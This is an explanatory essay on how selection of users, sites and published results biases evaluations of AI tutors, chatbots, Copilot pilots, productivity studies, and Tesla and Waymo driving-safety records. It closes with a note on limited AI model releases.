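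Students who chatted with Khanmigo more often had slightly higher scores, by about 0.006 SD for each weekly chat. The link disappeared when Oreopoulos and Low accounted for how many skills students had mastered. A company that reported only frequent chatters' results would have found a benefit, but those students were also practising more.

Oreopoulos and Low report that Khan Academy's leaders have called its tutor, Khanmigo, "a non-event" for most students. The leaders concluded that students weren't seeking out its help, and redesigned the software to make it part of practice. Khan says all partner districts will use the new version this school year. An earlier change gives some reason to doubt that the redesign will increase student use. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, and the share of sessions in which students sent a message did not detectably change.

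### Heavy chatbot use and loneliness

Comparisons by amount of use can also make a tool look harmful. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT and emotional wellbeing. In the first, OpenAI searched more than three million conversations for emotional content with automated classifiers and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence on the chatbot. Because people chose how much to use ChatGPT and whether to answer the survey, these results don't show what effect heavy use had on them.

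The second study was a four-week trial with 981 participants. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or conversations on any subject. They asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. People who used it for longer were lonelier at the end, socialized less with other people and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot.

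The trial randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and the type of conversation. If people given an expressive voice had ended up lonelier than people given text, the voice would be the likely cause. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so the link between long use and loneliness comes from an ordinary comparison of heavy and light users. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether four weeks of use makes people lonelier than no use.

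People may turn to chatbots because they are lonely. Suppose everyone scores 2.0 on a loneliness scale until one person in ten goes through a breakup, which raises their score to 2.8. These people start talking to a chatbot for half an hour a day, which lowers their score to 2.5. Heavy users would then be 0.5 points lonelier than everyone else, although the chatbot had made them less lonely. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the study wouldn't help, because the breakups came later. Chatbots could also make people lonelier by taking up evenings they would otherwise have spent with friends, and the trial's data fit either explanation.

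Before the 2018 American midterm elections, the economists Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Deactivation improved their wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations. The harm from Facebook was small, and much smaller than a comparison of heavier and lighter users would have suggested.

Researchers have randomized chatbot use in several ways, and so far the results don't show that it makes people lonelier. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a randomly assigned AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The benefit is less clear over a longer period. Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran trials with 3,532 participants that varied their exposure to chatbots designed to seek a relationship with the user. A month of extensive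 use brought no discernible benefit to psychological and social health.

Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Participants who got immediate access improved more over four weeks than those on a waiting list. All of them had volunteered for treatment, and the research team monitored their conversations, so the result is weak evidence about a lonely person who talks to a general chatbot every night. In the first two of these studies, the researchers also set the sessions, which may be much shorter than the heaviest users choose. To test that kind of use, researchers would have to find people who already talk to a chatbot for hours a day and pay a random half of them to cut back.

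## Which pilots are run and which results are published

Random assignment makes the comparison inside a trial fair, but somebody still decides where the trial takes place. If a company tests its AI tool only at firms that are keen to have it, each trial can be correct for its own participants while the average of all the trials is too high for everyone else. Economists call this site selection bias:

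site selection bias = average effect at the sites that ran trials − average effect at the sites where the tool would be used next

Studies that rely on charter school admission lotteries can include only oversubscribed schools, which are probably better than the rest. Measuring this kind of selection bias directly requires many trials of the same program, including trials at sites that joined late. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) uses such a collection of trials from American electricity suppliers.

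### 111 trials of one letter

Opower, an American company, sends letters to households on behalf of their electricity suppliers. Each letter compares the household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size, and gives tips for using less. Suppliers can easily run a randomized trial by leaving a random group of customers off the mailing list. By February 2013, 58 suppliers had run 111 such trials, covering 8.6 million households, about one in 12 in the country.

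Each trial had little self-selection, because households had to phone their supplier to stop the letters and only about 0.6% did so in the first year. Opower also gave Allcott the results of all 111 trials, so no disappointing ones were missing.

At the first ten sites, which covered 508,000 households, Opower's letters cut electricity use by 1.67% in the first year. Press reports said Opower consistently saved about 2%, and the consultancy McKinsey predicted "immense" potential for such programs. At the next 101 sites, the average saving was 1.26%, about a quarter less.

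Allcott tested whether an analyst could have predicted the lower figure from the first ten sites. In those trials, the letters worked better in homes that were larger, used more electricity than their neighbours, or had electric heating or a pool. He made two predictions. One adjusted the early result for differences in these characteristics between the early and later sites, and the other gave more weight to early households that resembled the later ones.

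| | Electricity saved in the first year |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | 1.67% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by adjusting for household characteristics | 1.92% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by reweighting households | 1.66% |
| Later 101 sites, measured | 1.26% |

Neither method improved the prediction, and the first made it worse because later sites had more homes with electric heating, which were expected to save more. In a nationwide program, the two predictions would have overstated first-year savings by $920 million and $560 million.

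### Why the first sites did best

If a feature of a supplier makes it more likely to join early and also makes its customers save more, that feature pushes up the early results. Allcott therefore estimated one equation for whether a supplier was among Opower's first ten partners and another for how much its customers saved, and looked for features that mattered in both.

| Feature of the supplier | Chance of being an early partner | Customers' savings | Effect on early results |
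|---|---|---|---|
| Richer, more environmentalist customers | Higher | Larger | Pushes them up |
| Owned by investors | Lower | Smaller by 0.49 points | Pushes them up |
| Owned by a city | Lower | Smaller by 0.37 points | Pushes them up |
| More customers | Higher, but uncertain | Smaller, but uncertain | May push them down |

The ownership rows compare investor-owned suppliers with cooperatives and other non-profits. Investor-owned suppliers usually have little reason to help customers buy less electricity, and many waited to join until the early trials had succeeded or state rules on conservation had tightened. Their customers may also trust them less. In environmentalist areas, both the managers and the customers who received the letters were more interested in saving energy.

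Suppliers also tended to start with their heaviest users. A household whose letter showed its use 10 percentage points higher relative to its neighbours' saved an extra 0.27 percentage points. Among suppliers that ran several trials, each new trial saved 0.091 points less than the one before. When Allcott adjusted for how much electricity each trial's control group used, the decline shrank to 0.059 points, so starting with heavy users explains about a third of it.

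The bias in Opower's sites came from which suppliers agreed to take part. Opower doesn't seem to have picked flattering sites on purpose, since its founders approached 50 to 100 suppliers to sign up the first ten and had little idea where the letters would work best.

The recorded features of suppliers explain just under a third of the fall in savings between earlier and later sites. The rest may reflect unrecorded features or a change over time, like the drop in the gains from Massachusetts charter schools. Allcott measured each site's first year, so the results would look much the same if people everywhere had become less responsive to such letters.

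Adding more trials fixed the problem only slowly. Savings averaged 1.31% across all 111 sites, with a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points between sites. The average of ten randomly chosen sites would typically differ from the overall average by about 0.14 points, but the average of the first ten differed by 0.36. The 111 sites were not typical of the country either. Applying their average to all 882 large American suppliers gives first-year savings of $1.80 billion, but after adjusting for the suppliers' characteristics, Allcott predicted $1.45 billion.

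Randomized trials are still worth running despite these problems. At the first ten sites, comparing electricity use before and after the letters gave an estimate of 2.92% savings, while the trials showed 1.67%. That error is about three times as large as the error from using the first ten trials to predict the later ones.

### Where AI pilots take place

Allcott also compared American hospitals that had hosted clinical trials of surgery or radiation with hospitals that hadn't. The trial hospitals were larger, did more surgery and had about six more of 21 advanced technologies. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck, using only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. The operation worked in the trials, and its use nearly doubled. Wennberg and colleagues, whose study Allcott describes, then found that death rates were significantly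 higher at hospitals outside the trials, and that drugs might have been better for some of the patients there. An AI system that flags suspicious scans could similarly work less well at hospitals with too few specialists to follow up. The same concern applies to safety records from limited releases of AI products.

AI pilots in offices probably share some of Opower's selection mechanisms. Managers who volunteer their teams are likely to be enthusiastic about AI, and their staff may be more willing than others to learn the tool. Organizations may also give the first licences to people who write and summarize documents all day, the equivalent of Opower's heavy electricity users.

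Researchers still can't use Allcott's figures to decide how much to discount AI results. Opower's letters stayed much the same from site to site, while AI tools often improve between a pilot and a full rollout, so reluctant late adopters might gain more than the early enthusiasts did. Pilots can also understate the benefit of a tool that doesn't change, because an organization that volunteers for every new program may already have several good ones, which leaves less for the next one to improve.

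### Copilot in the British civil service

In late 2024, the British government gave 20,000 civil servants in 12 organizations three-month licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The headline result of the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) was that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

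The figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial. Users chose a range for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to more than an hour. Analysts took the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. Although the title calls the trial an experiment, it had no comparison group, and no one timed the same work without Copilot.

About 36% of licence holders answered the survey, and they seem to have been the more active ones. Only 2% of them said they had not used Copilot at all, but Microsoft's usage data show that about 20% of licence holders had not touched it in the previous 30 days. If these figures are comparable, roughly 30% of the people who didn't answer were inactive. Even if everyone else saved as much as the respondents, the average across all licence holders would be about 21 minutes. (The 60-minute cap works in the opposite direction,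 since some users may have saved more.)

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organizations, gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers, who had to agree to take part in the evaluation. It gave the other 30% or so to a random sample of staff in Britain, balanced by grade and by part of the department. It included the random sample to make the participants more representative, according to its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025).

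The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week in November 2024 and received 300 usable ones. Volunteers wrote 82% and randomly chosen staff 18%, which implies that about 35% of volunteers returned a diary but only about 18% of the others. The two groups' satisfaction with Copilot did not differ significantly, but this is weak evidence that they had the same experience. Only about 54 diaries came from randomly chosen staff, so the test could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points in the share who were satisfied. The randomly chosen staff who completed a diary were also probably keener than those who did not. The department did not publish separate time savings for the two groups.

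The department could have run a much stronger test by also surveying a few hundred people who were eligible for the random draw but missed out. It could then have estimated an intention-to-treat effect, as in the charter-school lottery studies. Instead, staff without licences took part only in a few interviews and short timed exercises.

The diaries were better than most surveys at not counting extra work as hours saved, a problem in Anthropic's survey of its staff. For each task, users recorded how long it took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without. If they didn't use the result, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time as a loss. With this adjustment, the average saving on a data analysis task fell from 2 hours to 0.6, and generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. The saving on drafting documents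 fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

The department checked the diaries by watching 11 people do set tasks. Those with Copilot summarized reports in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for those without it. They took longer to analyze data in Excel, 25 minutes compared with about 21, and their work was less accurate. The diaries had shown savings on such tasks. Each group had only two or three people, so differences in individual skill could explain any of these results. The department found no robust evidence that saved time had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on this.

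### A pilot with a comparison group

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits and pensions, published a better documented evaluation in January 2026. For *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), researchers surveyed 1,716 of the 3,549 staff who had received Copilot licences between October 2024 and March 2025, and 2,535 staff without licences. The licences had gone, first come, first served, to volunteers and people their colleagues had nominated.

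The two groups had fairly similar jobs and grades, but very different attitudes to AI. On a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, the link between having a licence and civil service grade was 0.11. For initial interest in Copilot it was 0.48. The researchers showed how their estimates changed as they adjusted for more of these differences:

| Adjusted for | Minutes saved per day | Gain in job satisfaction (7-point scale) |
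|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.70 |
| Part of the department, grade, gender, age, job and health | 11 | 0.67 |
| The above and interest in AI | 19 | 0.58 |
| The above and experience with AI tools | 19 | 0.56 |

Enthusiasm for AI seems to have made Copilot look better for job satisfaction and worse for saving time. The department suggests, as an explanation for the time result, that keen users may spend longer on routine tasks anyway, for example because they enjoy experimenting.

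The adjustment for interest may be misleading. The survey asked people how interested they had been when they first heard about Copilot, but licence holders answered after months of using it. Someone who ended up liking Copilot might remember having been keen all along. In that case, the researchers were partly adjusting for an effect of the tool, which can bias the estimate in either direction. Adjusting for this one question changed the estimated time saving from 11 minutes to 19, so the final figure depends heavily on people's memories.

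The 19 minutes is the average of the estimated daily savings on eight kinds of task, which range from 9 minutes on meeting notes to 26 on searching for information. Someone who did all eight every day would save more than two and a half hours, yet only 30% of users said Copilot saved them more than an hour a day. Either few people do most of these tasks daily, or users and non-users reported their time differently.

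The trial also left out frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, the offices that help people find work. Applying its results to them would repeat the mistake of predicting later savings from Opower's first ten sites. Researchers also can't pool the British pilots to check for site selection, as Allcott did, because the departments measured different things. The Department for Business and Trade warns that its findings aren't comparable with those of other departments.

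### Which results reach the public

Selection also happens after a trial. Researchers may not write up a study that found no effect, journals may reject it, and companies can keep quiet about a failed pilot. This is called publication bias, and researchers who combine many studies can look for signs of it in the published ones.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) gathered 45 studies of generative AI and work by searching two academic databases, following up references and watching social media for new papers. They kept studies that measured the quantity or quality of real work tasks, and dropped those that measured only workers' own impressions or students' grades. Most of the studies randomly gave some people access to an AI tool. Others used events such as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. The most common task was writing software.

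Of the 45 abstracts, 31 report that AI raised productivity, 12 report mixed effects and only two report no significant effect. Twenty abstracts state a percentage gain, averaging about 33%. The gains in the full papers are smaller. Coupé and Wu could convert 1,161 estimates from 41 studies into percentages, and the median was 14.7%. When they gave more weight to precise estimates and allowed for many coming from the same study, the average was 16.7%, about half the average in the abstracts.

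Coupé and Wu checked for publication bias with a funnel plot, a graph of each estimate's size against its precision. Large, precise studies should cluster near the true average, and small ones should scatter widely on both sides of it. If small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, one side of the funnel looks empty. Their plot had more estimates on the high side.

They then estimated how much the reported gain rises with a study's standard error, which measures how far luck could have moved the result:

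reported gain = corrected average + slope × standard error

The corrected average, 7.4%, is the gain the equation predicts for a perfectly precise study, with a standard error of zero. The slope is about 1.5, so the equation predicts an average reported gain of about 10% for studies with a standard error of 2 percentage points and about 22% for those with a standard error of 10 points.

This straight-line version tends to overcorrect when the tool works. Suppose AI raises output by 17%. A study with a standard error of 2 points will almost certainly find a clear gain and get published, so precise studies need almost no correction. A study with a standard error of 10 points needs a result of about 20% to be statistically significant, so the ones that get published are mostly those that overestimate the gain. Because the bias is concentrated in imprecise studies, statisticians often replace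 the standard error in the equation with its square. The usual rule is to do this if the straight-line version finds an average clearly above zero, which it did here.

| Method | Average productivity gain |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all estimates | 26.2% |
| Weighted average, no correction | 16.7% |
| Corrected using the standard error | 7.4% |
| Corrected using the squared standard error | 16.7% |

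With the squared version, the average returned to exactly its original value. Coupé and Wu prefer this figure, which they round to 17%, and conclude that there is little evidence of serious publication bias. But the statistic they used to choose between ways of weighting the studies indicates that the straight-line version fits the data better. A range of 7% to 17% is a fairer summary of their results than 17% alone.

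### What the correction can miss

The correction assumes that imprecise studies report larger gains because those with disappointing results are missing. They may also report larger gains because AI helps more with the tasks they test. A small experiment may use a short writing task that suits a chatbot, while a large one follows a company's staff through their ordinary work. Correcting for the standard error would then remove a real difference between tasks.

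Turning results into percentages can produce the same link between large effects and large standard errors, even if every study was published. If workers without AI complete very few tasks, dividing by that small number inflates both the percentage gain and its standard error. Coupé and Wu repeated the analysis with a measure based on correlations, which avoids this problem. It was available for 1,934 estimates, and their average fell only from 0.109 to 0.093 with the straight-line correction and to 0.098 with the squared one. This supports their view that publication bias is modest.

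Later reviews also give mixed evidence of publication bias. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, found in its October 2026 run that smaller experiments reported larger benefits from giving people AI. A second method, which estimates how many results are missing from one side of a funnel plot, found none missing. For the harder test of whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone, the link between experiment size and effect was not statistically significant. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found no signs of bias with either method in studies of how AI affects learning to program.

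All these methods detect missing results only if precise and imprecise studies have different results. If both large and small trials were run at firms keen on AI, they would all overstate the gain by a similar amount, and the funnel plot would look balanced. A company that sells an AI tool could help by doing what Opower did and giving an independent researcher the results from every customer that tried it, including those that cancelled after the pilot.

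## Safety records from chosen roads and chosen users

A safety record is the number of harms divided by exposure, the amount of use during which harm could have happened. The rate is usually crashes per million miles for cars, and might be cases of misuse per million users for an AI model. Selection can affect exposure if people use a system mainly where little can go wrong. It can also affect the count of harms if some crashes never reach the data or if two groups define a crash differently.

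Suppose a driver-assistance system is as safe as a human driver. Both crash once per million miles on highways, which have no pedestrians or intersections, and three times per million miles on city streets. People switch the system on for long highway trips and drive themselves around town.

| | Share of miles on highways | Highway crashes per million miles | City crashes per million miles | All crashes per million miles |
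|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Human drivers | 30% | 1 | 3 | 2.4 |

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise half as many crashes per mile, although switching the system on makes no trip safer. Analysts who know the crash rate on each type of road can correct for this by working out the system's rate on human drivers' mix of roads:

adjusted rate = sum over road types of (human drivers' share of miles × system's crash rate)

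Here the adjusted rate is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4, the same as the human rate. The adjustment corrects only for recorded differences. If drivers also switch the system off in heavy rain, its highway miles will be easier than human drivers' highway miles, and the adjusted rate will still be too low.

### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. According to the news site Electrek, Tesla's safety page reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. A major collision is one in which an airbag or similar restraint deploys. On these figures, driving with FSD is eight times safer.

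Part of this gap comes from the cars, since the average car on North American roads is more than 12 years old and lacks many modern safety features. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) includes Tesla's figures for its own cars without FSD. Old Teslas without features such as automatic emergency braking had one major collision per 855,000 miles, while newer Teslas driven manually had about one per 2.2 million miles. FSD is about 2.4 times safer than those newer Teslas, rather than eight times safer.

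Differences in how crashes are defined also favor FSD in the comparison. Tesla estimated the American average from federal data on crashes in which at least one car needed towing, because it judged them the closest match to its own major collisions. But a car can need towing even when no airbag deploys, and such crashes count against the average driver but not against FSD. In a letter to the American road-safety agency, two senators pointed out that Tesla could have used federal data on airbag deployments instead (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

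Tesla's fairest comparison is between its own cars with FSD on and those that people drive themselves. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for approval in Europe, gives these rates for North America in 2025:

| Road type | Share of manual miles | Share of FSD miles | Manual: major collisions per million miles | FSD: major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
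| Highways | 46% | 63% | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Other main roads | 10% | 11% | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Busy local roads | 33% | 22% | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Quiet local roads | 11% | 4% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Across all roads, cars with FSD on had 61% fewer major collisions per mile. If they had driven the same mix of roads as manual drivers, the reduction would be about 48%. FSD had fewer collisions on every type of road, so road type explains only a small part of its advantage.

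Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and that drivers' choices about when to use FSD may introduce "potential selection effects". FSD was on for only about 7% of the miles in the table, so drivers could be selective about when they used it. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, cites reports that FSD turns off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. Owners who pay for FSD may also be older and live in richer areas with better roads. Selection could instead make FSD look less safe if people use it when they are tired or drunk, and Koopman mentions anecdotal evidence of drunk drivers doing so.

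Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the feature was on in the five seconds before impact, while the American road-safety agency's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from FSD ten seconds before a crash, Tesla therefore counts it as a manual crash. Because the data included only 382 major collisions with FSD, compared with 12,668 in manual driving, reclassifying 100 manual crashes as FSD crashes would raise FSD's rate by 26% and lower the manual rate by less than 1%. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many such crashes there are. Koopman also notes that Tesla may receive no data from a crash violent enough to destroy the car's communications equipment. This probably distorts the comparison with the American average more than the comparison between FSD and manual driving in Teslas, since manual crashes can also destroy the equipment.

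Koopman argues that the flaws make Tesla's figures useless for judging how safe FSD is in practice. For selection to explain all of the remaining 48%, manual miles would have to be about twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same type of road. That would be a large difference, but most of the advantage in an earlier Tesla claim disappeared once a researcher adjusted for road type. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, June 2026) describes a Reuters review which found that Tesla had presented its published safety figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands.

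The earlier claim concerned Autopilot, an older Tesla system that until recently was meant for highways. Goodall (2023) examined Tesla's quarterly safety reports from July 2018 to March 2021 in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*. Cars on Autopilot had 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas whose drivers had only the standard safety features. But a study of 28 cars, mostly Teslas, had found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more, compared with only 30% of other miles.

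Goodall took the difference in risk between road types from a separate study that recorded 3,500 American drivers in their own cars. They crashed about twice as often per mile off highways as on them. After Goodall used this ratio to adjust the crash rates of both groups of Teslas to the same mix of roads, Autopilot's advantage fell from 43% to 10%. Autopilot had the higher crash rate in two of the 11 quarters.

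Goodall also adjusted for age. Nearly half of Tesla owners in a 2018 survey were between 55 and 74, compared with 27% of American drivers, and fewer than 1% were under 25, the age group that crashes most. If Teslas had drivers of the same ages as the general public, their crash rates would be about 11% higher. The age adjustment matters mainly for comparisons with the average American driver, because the same Tesla owners drive both with and without Autopilot. The adjustments depend on the assumption that risk varies by road and age among Tesla drivers as it does among other drivers. The data on Autopilot use also come from only a few cars, mostly around Boston.

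### The 40% claim

In January 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety agency, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed a fatal crash in Florida. It reported that the rate of crashes with airbag deployments had fallen by "almost 40 percent" after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. News organizations and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, publicized the figure widely.

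The agency's comparison was better than Tesla's later ones in one respect, because it counted all miles after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on. An intention-to-treat analysis similarly counts everyone offered a treatment. Drivers' choices about when to switch the system on therefore couldn't bias the result.

NHTSA did not publish its data. Quality Control Systems Corp., a small research firm, requested the data in February 2017, sued four months later and received them in November 2018. Its *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) reports that only 13% of the 43,781 cars had an exact mileage for when Autosteer was installed. The table shows airbag crashes per million miles.

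| Cars | Crashes before Autosteer | Counted miles before | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation (5,714) | 32 | 42.0 million | 0.76 | 1.21 |
| Gap between last reading before and first reading after (8,881) | 36 | 22.7 million | 1.59 | 0.71 |
| No reading before installation (14,260) | 15 | 0 | – | 0.59 |
| Agency assumed Autosteer from new (14,791) | 3 | 0 | – | 0.77 |
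| All cars, including 135 others | 86 | 64.8 million | 1.33 | 0.81 |

The agency treated missing miles as zero. In the third and fourth rows, it counted 18 crashes before installation but no miles. Removing those crashes from the "before" rate shrinks the drop from 39% to about 23%. In the second row, the agency also ignored the miles driven between the two readings. Those were 2.6 times the miles it counted before installation, so adding even some of them would have lowered the "before" rate considerably.

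Among the cars with complete data, the crash rate rose by 59% after installation. This isn't good evidence that Autosteer caused crashes, either. Quality Control Systems Corp. doubted that even these data were accurate, partly because cars with more miles seemed less likely to have crashed. A car also had to survive until Tesla released Autosteer to get into this group, so the data leave out crashes that wrecked cars before then but include those that wrecked cars afterwards. This selection effect would make Autosteer look more dangerous than it was.

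The researchers suggested that a better comparison group would be Teslas of the same models and years that never had Autopilot. The agency could then have used difference-in-differences, which would also have accounted for other changes, such as the safety features that Tesla introduced before Autosteer.

Insurance data showed a more modest effect. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an American insurance research group, found 13% fewer collision claims for Teslas with Autopilot enabled but no significant change in other claims, including injury claims. By May 2018, before releasing the data, the agency had begun to call its own assessment "cursory". After the reanalysis came out, it told reporters it was reviewing the findings, according to Autocar Pro's *Tesla safety rating labelled 'implausible' in new report*.

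### Waymo and the human benchmark

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its data avoid one of the main selection problems in Tesla's, because no driver chooses when to switch the system on. But Waymo chooses the cities and streets, and its cars may drive at different hours from most people. A fair comparison with human drivers needs a crash rate for people doing similar driving, which researchers call a benchmark.

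Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes highways from both sides of the comparison. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas usually have more crashes. Finally, it raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that the agency estimates go unreported to the police. This last step improves Waymo's result slightly, from a reduction in injury crashes of about 74% to 82%.

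The human benchmark is 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.0 in Phoenix. If Waymo had compared its San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers, its advantage would have seemed much smaller.

Waymo can't match its benchmark to the hours its cars drive, because the official mileage estimates are annual averages. Its research has found that crash rates are generally higher late at night. If its cars do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo looks less safe than it is, while a smaller share would make it look safer than it is.

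Waymo staff have published the method and successive results in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes a result covering 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* (2025) reports that they had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries in a later study of 56.7 million miles. By February 2026, Waymo was claiming a 90% reduction over 127 million miles, as quoted in Fortune (2026).

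The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The counts below follow from the reductions Waymo publishes. The 95% intervals in the last column account for chance variation in Waymo's counts but treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
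| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These reductions are too large for most of the remaining objections to explain. For example, Waymo's cars may have fewer injury crashes partly because they sometimes travel empty. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes.

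A more serious objection is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars. It can therefore be used to judge whether replacing average driving with Waymo would prevent crashes, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi with a sober professional driver needs a different comparison. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Waymo agrees that a comparison with taxi and ride-hailing drivers would be informative but says no suitable public data exist.

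The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. This suggests that the age of human drivers' cars explains little of the gap.

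Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers' rate, but the comparison covered only about a million of its driverless miles. Cruise, a rival company, had a much higher crash rate than the human drivers. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding its robotaxi service in December 2024, so the largest current safety record comes from a company that did well enough to stay in business. Cruise no longer adds to the average, just as closed charter schools are missing from lottery studies. Waymo's record is good evidence about its own robotaxis, but not about those of other companies.

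The record may not carry over to new cities either, much as results from the first pilot sites can overstate what happens later. Waymo's own rate varies little between cities, from 0.5 to 0.9 injury crashes per million miles. The human rate varies far more, so the percentage reduction depends mostly on how dangerous human driving is in each city. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco, 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles. It would probably be smaller in a quiet suburb, even if Waymo's cars drove just as well there. None of the cities in the data gets much snow, and Waymo has too few highway miles for a comparison. Waymo's researchers have calculated separate human crash rates for highways and other streets to use in future comparisons (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025).

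*Where ADS Crashes Differ* tests the pattern without using mileage, by comparing the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. It covers every company that reports crashes to the agency. If driverless cars avoid intersection crashes especially well, those crashes should make up a smaller share of their total, and this matches Waymo's results. The method avoids disputes about exposure, but it can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

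### What zero harms can show

Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so Waymo reports a reduction of 100% for each city. But a system with a real risk of harm can have none for a while through luck. A simple rule, called the rule of three, gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no events:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

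If each of n uses, counted as users, miles or trips, has a probability p of causing harm, the probability of no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is close to e^(−np), which equals 5% when np is about 3. So if the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no harm would be less than 5%.

The same result of zero therefore means different things in different cities:

| City | Miles | Highest plausible rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
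|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The data show that Waymo's rate is at least 70% lower than the human rate in Los Angeles, but only slightly lower in Austin. Based on this calculation alone, Waymo could be more dangerous than human drivers in Atlanta, although its record elsewhere makes that very unlikely.

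Tesla's European dossier covers about 793,000 miles that its engineering staff drove in eight countries with FSD on. Tesla found no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is still one per 264,000 miles, more than twice the rate of major collisions that Tesla gives for the average American driver. Tesla also decided which collisions were due to FSD's performance, and its engineering staff probably supervise the system more carefully than customers would.

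Deaths are so rare that even a very safe system has to drive an enormous number of miles before anyone can show that it is safe. Goodall cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock that it would take 100 cars driving day and night for 12.5 years to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no worse than the national average. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles.

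### AI models with a limited release

AI developers sometimes give a new system to a small group before, or instead of, releasing it to everyone. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version. At the end, it reported finding no strong evidence of misuse. In February 2026, OpenAI started a program called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives people who verify their identity fuller use of its models for security work.

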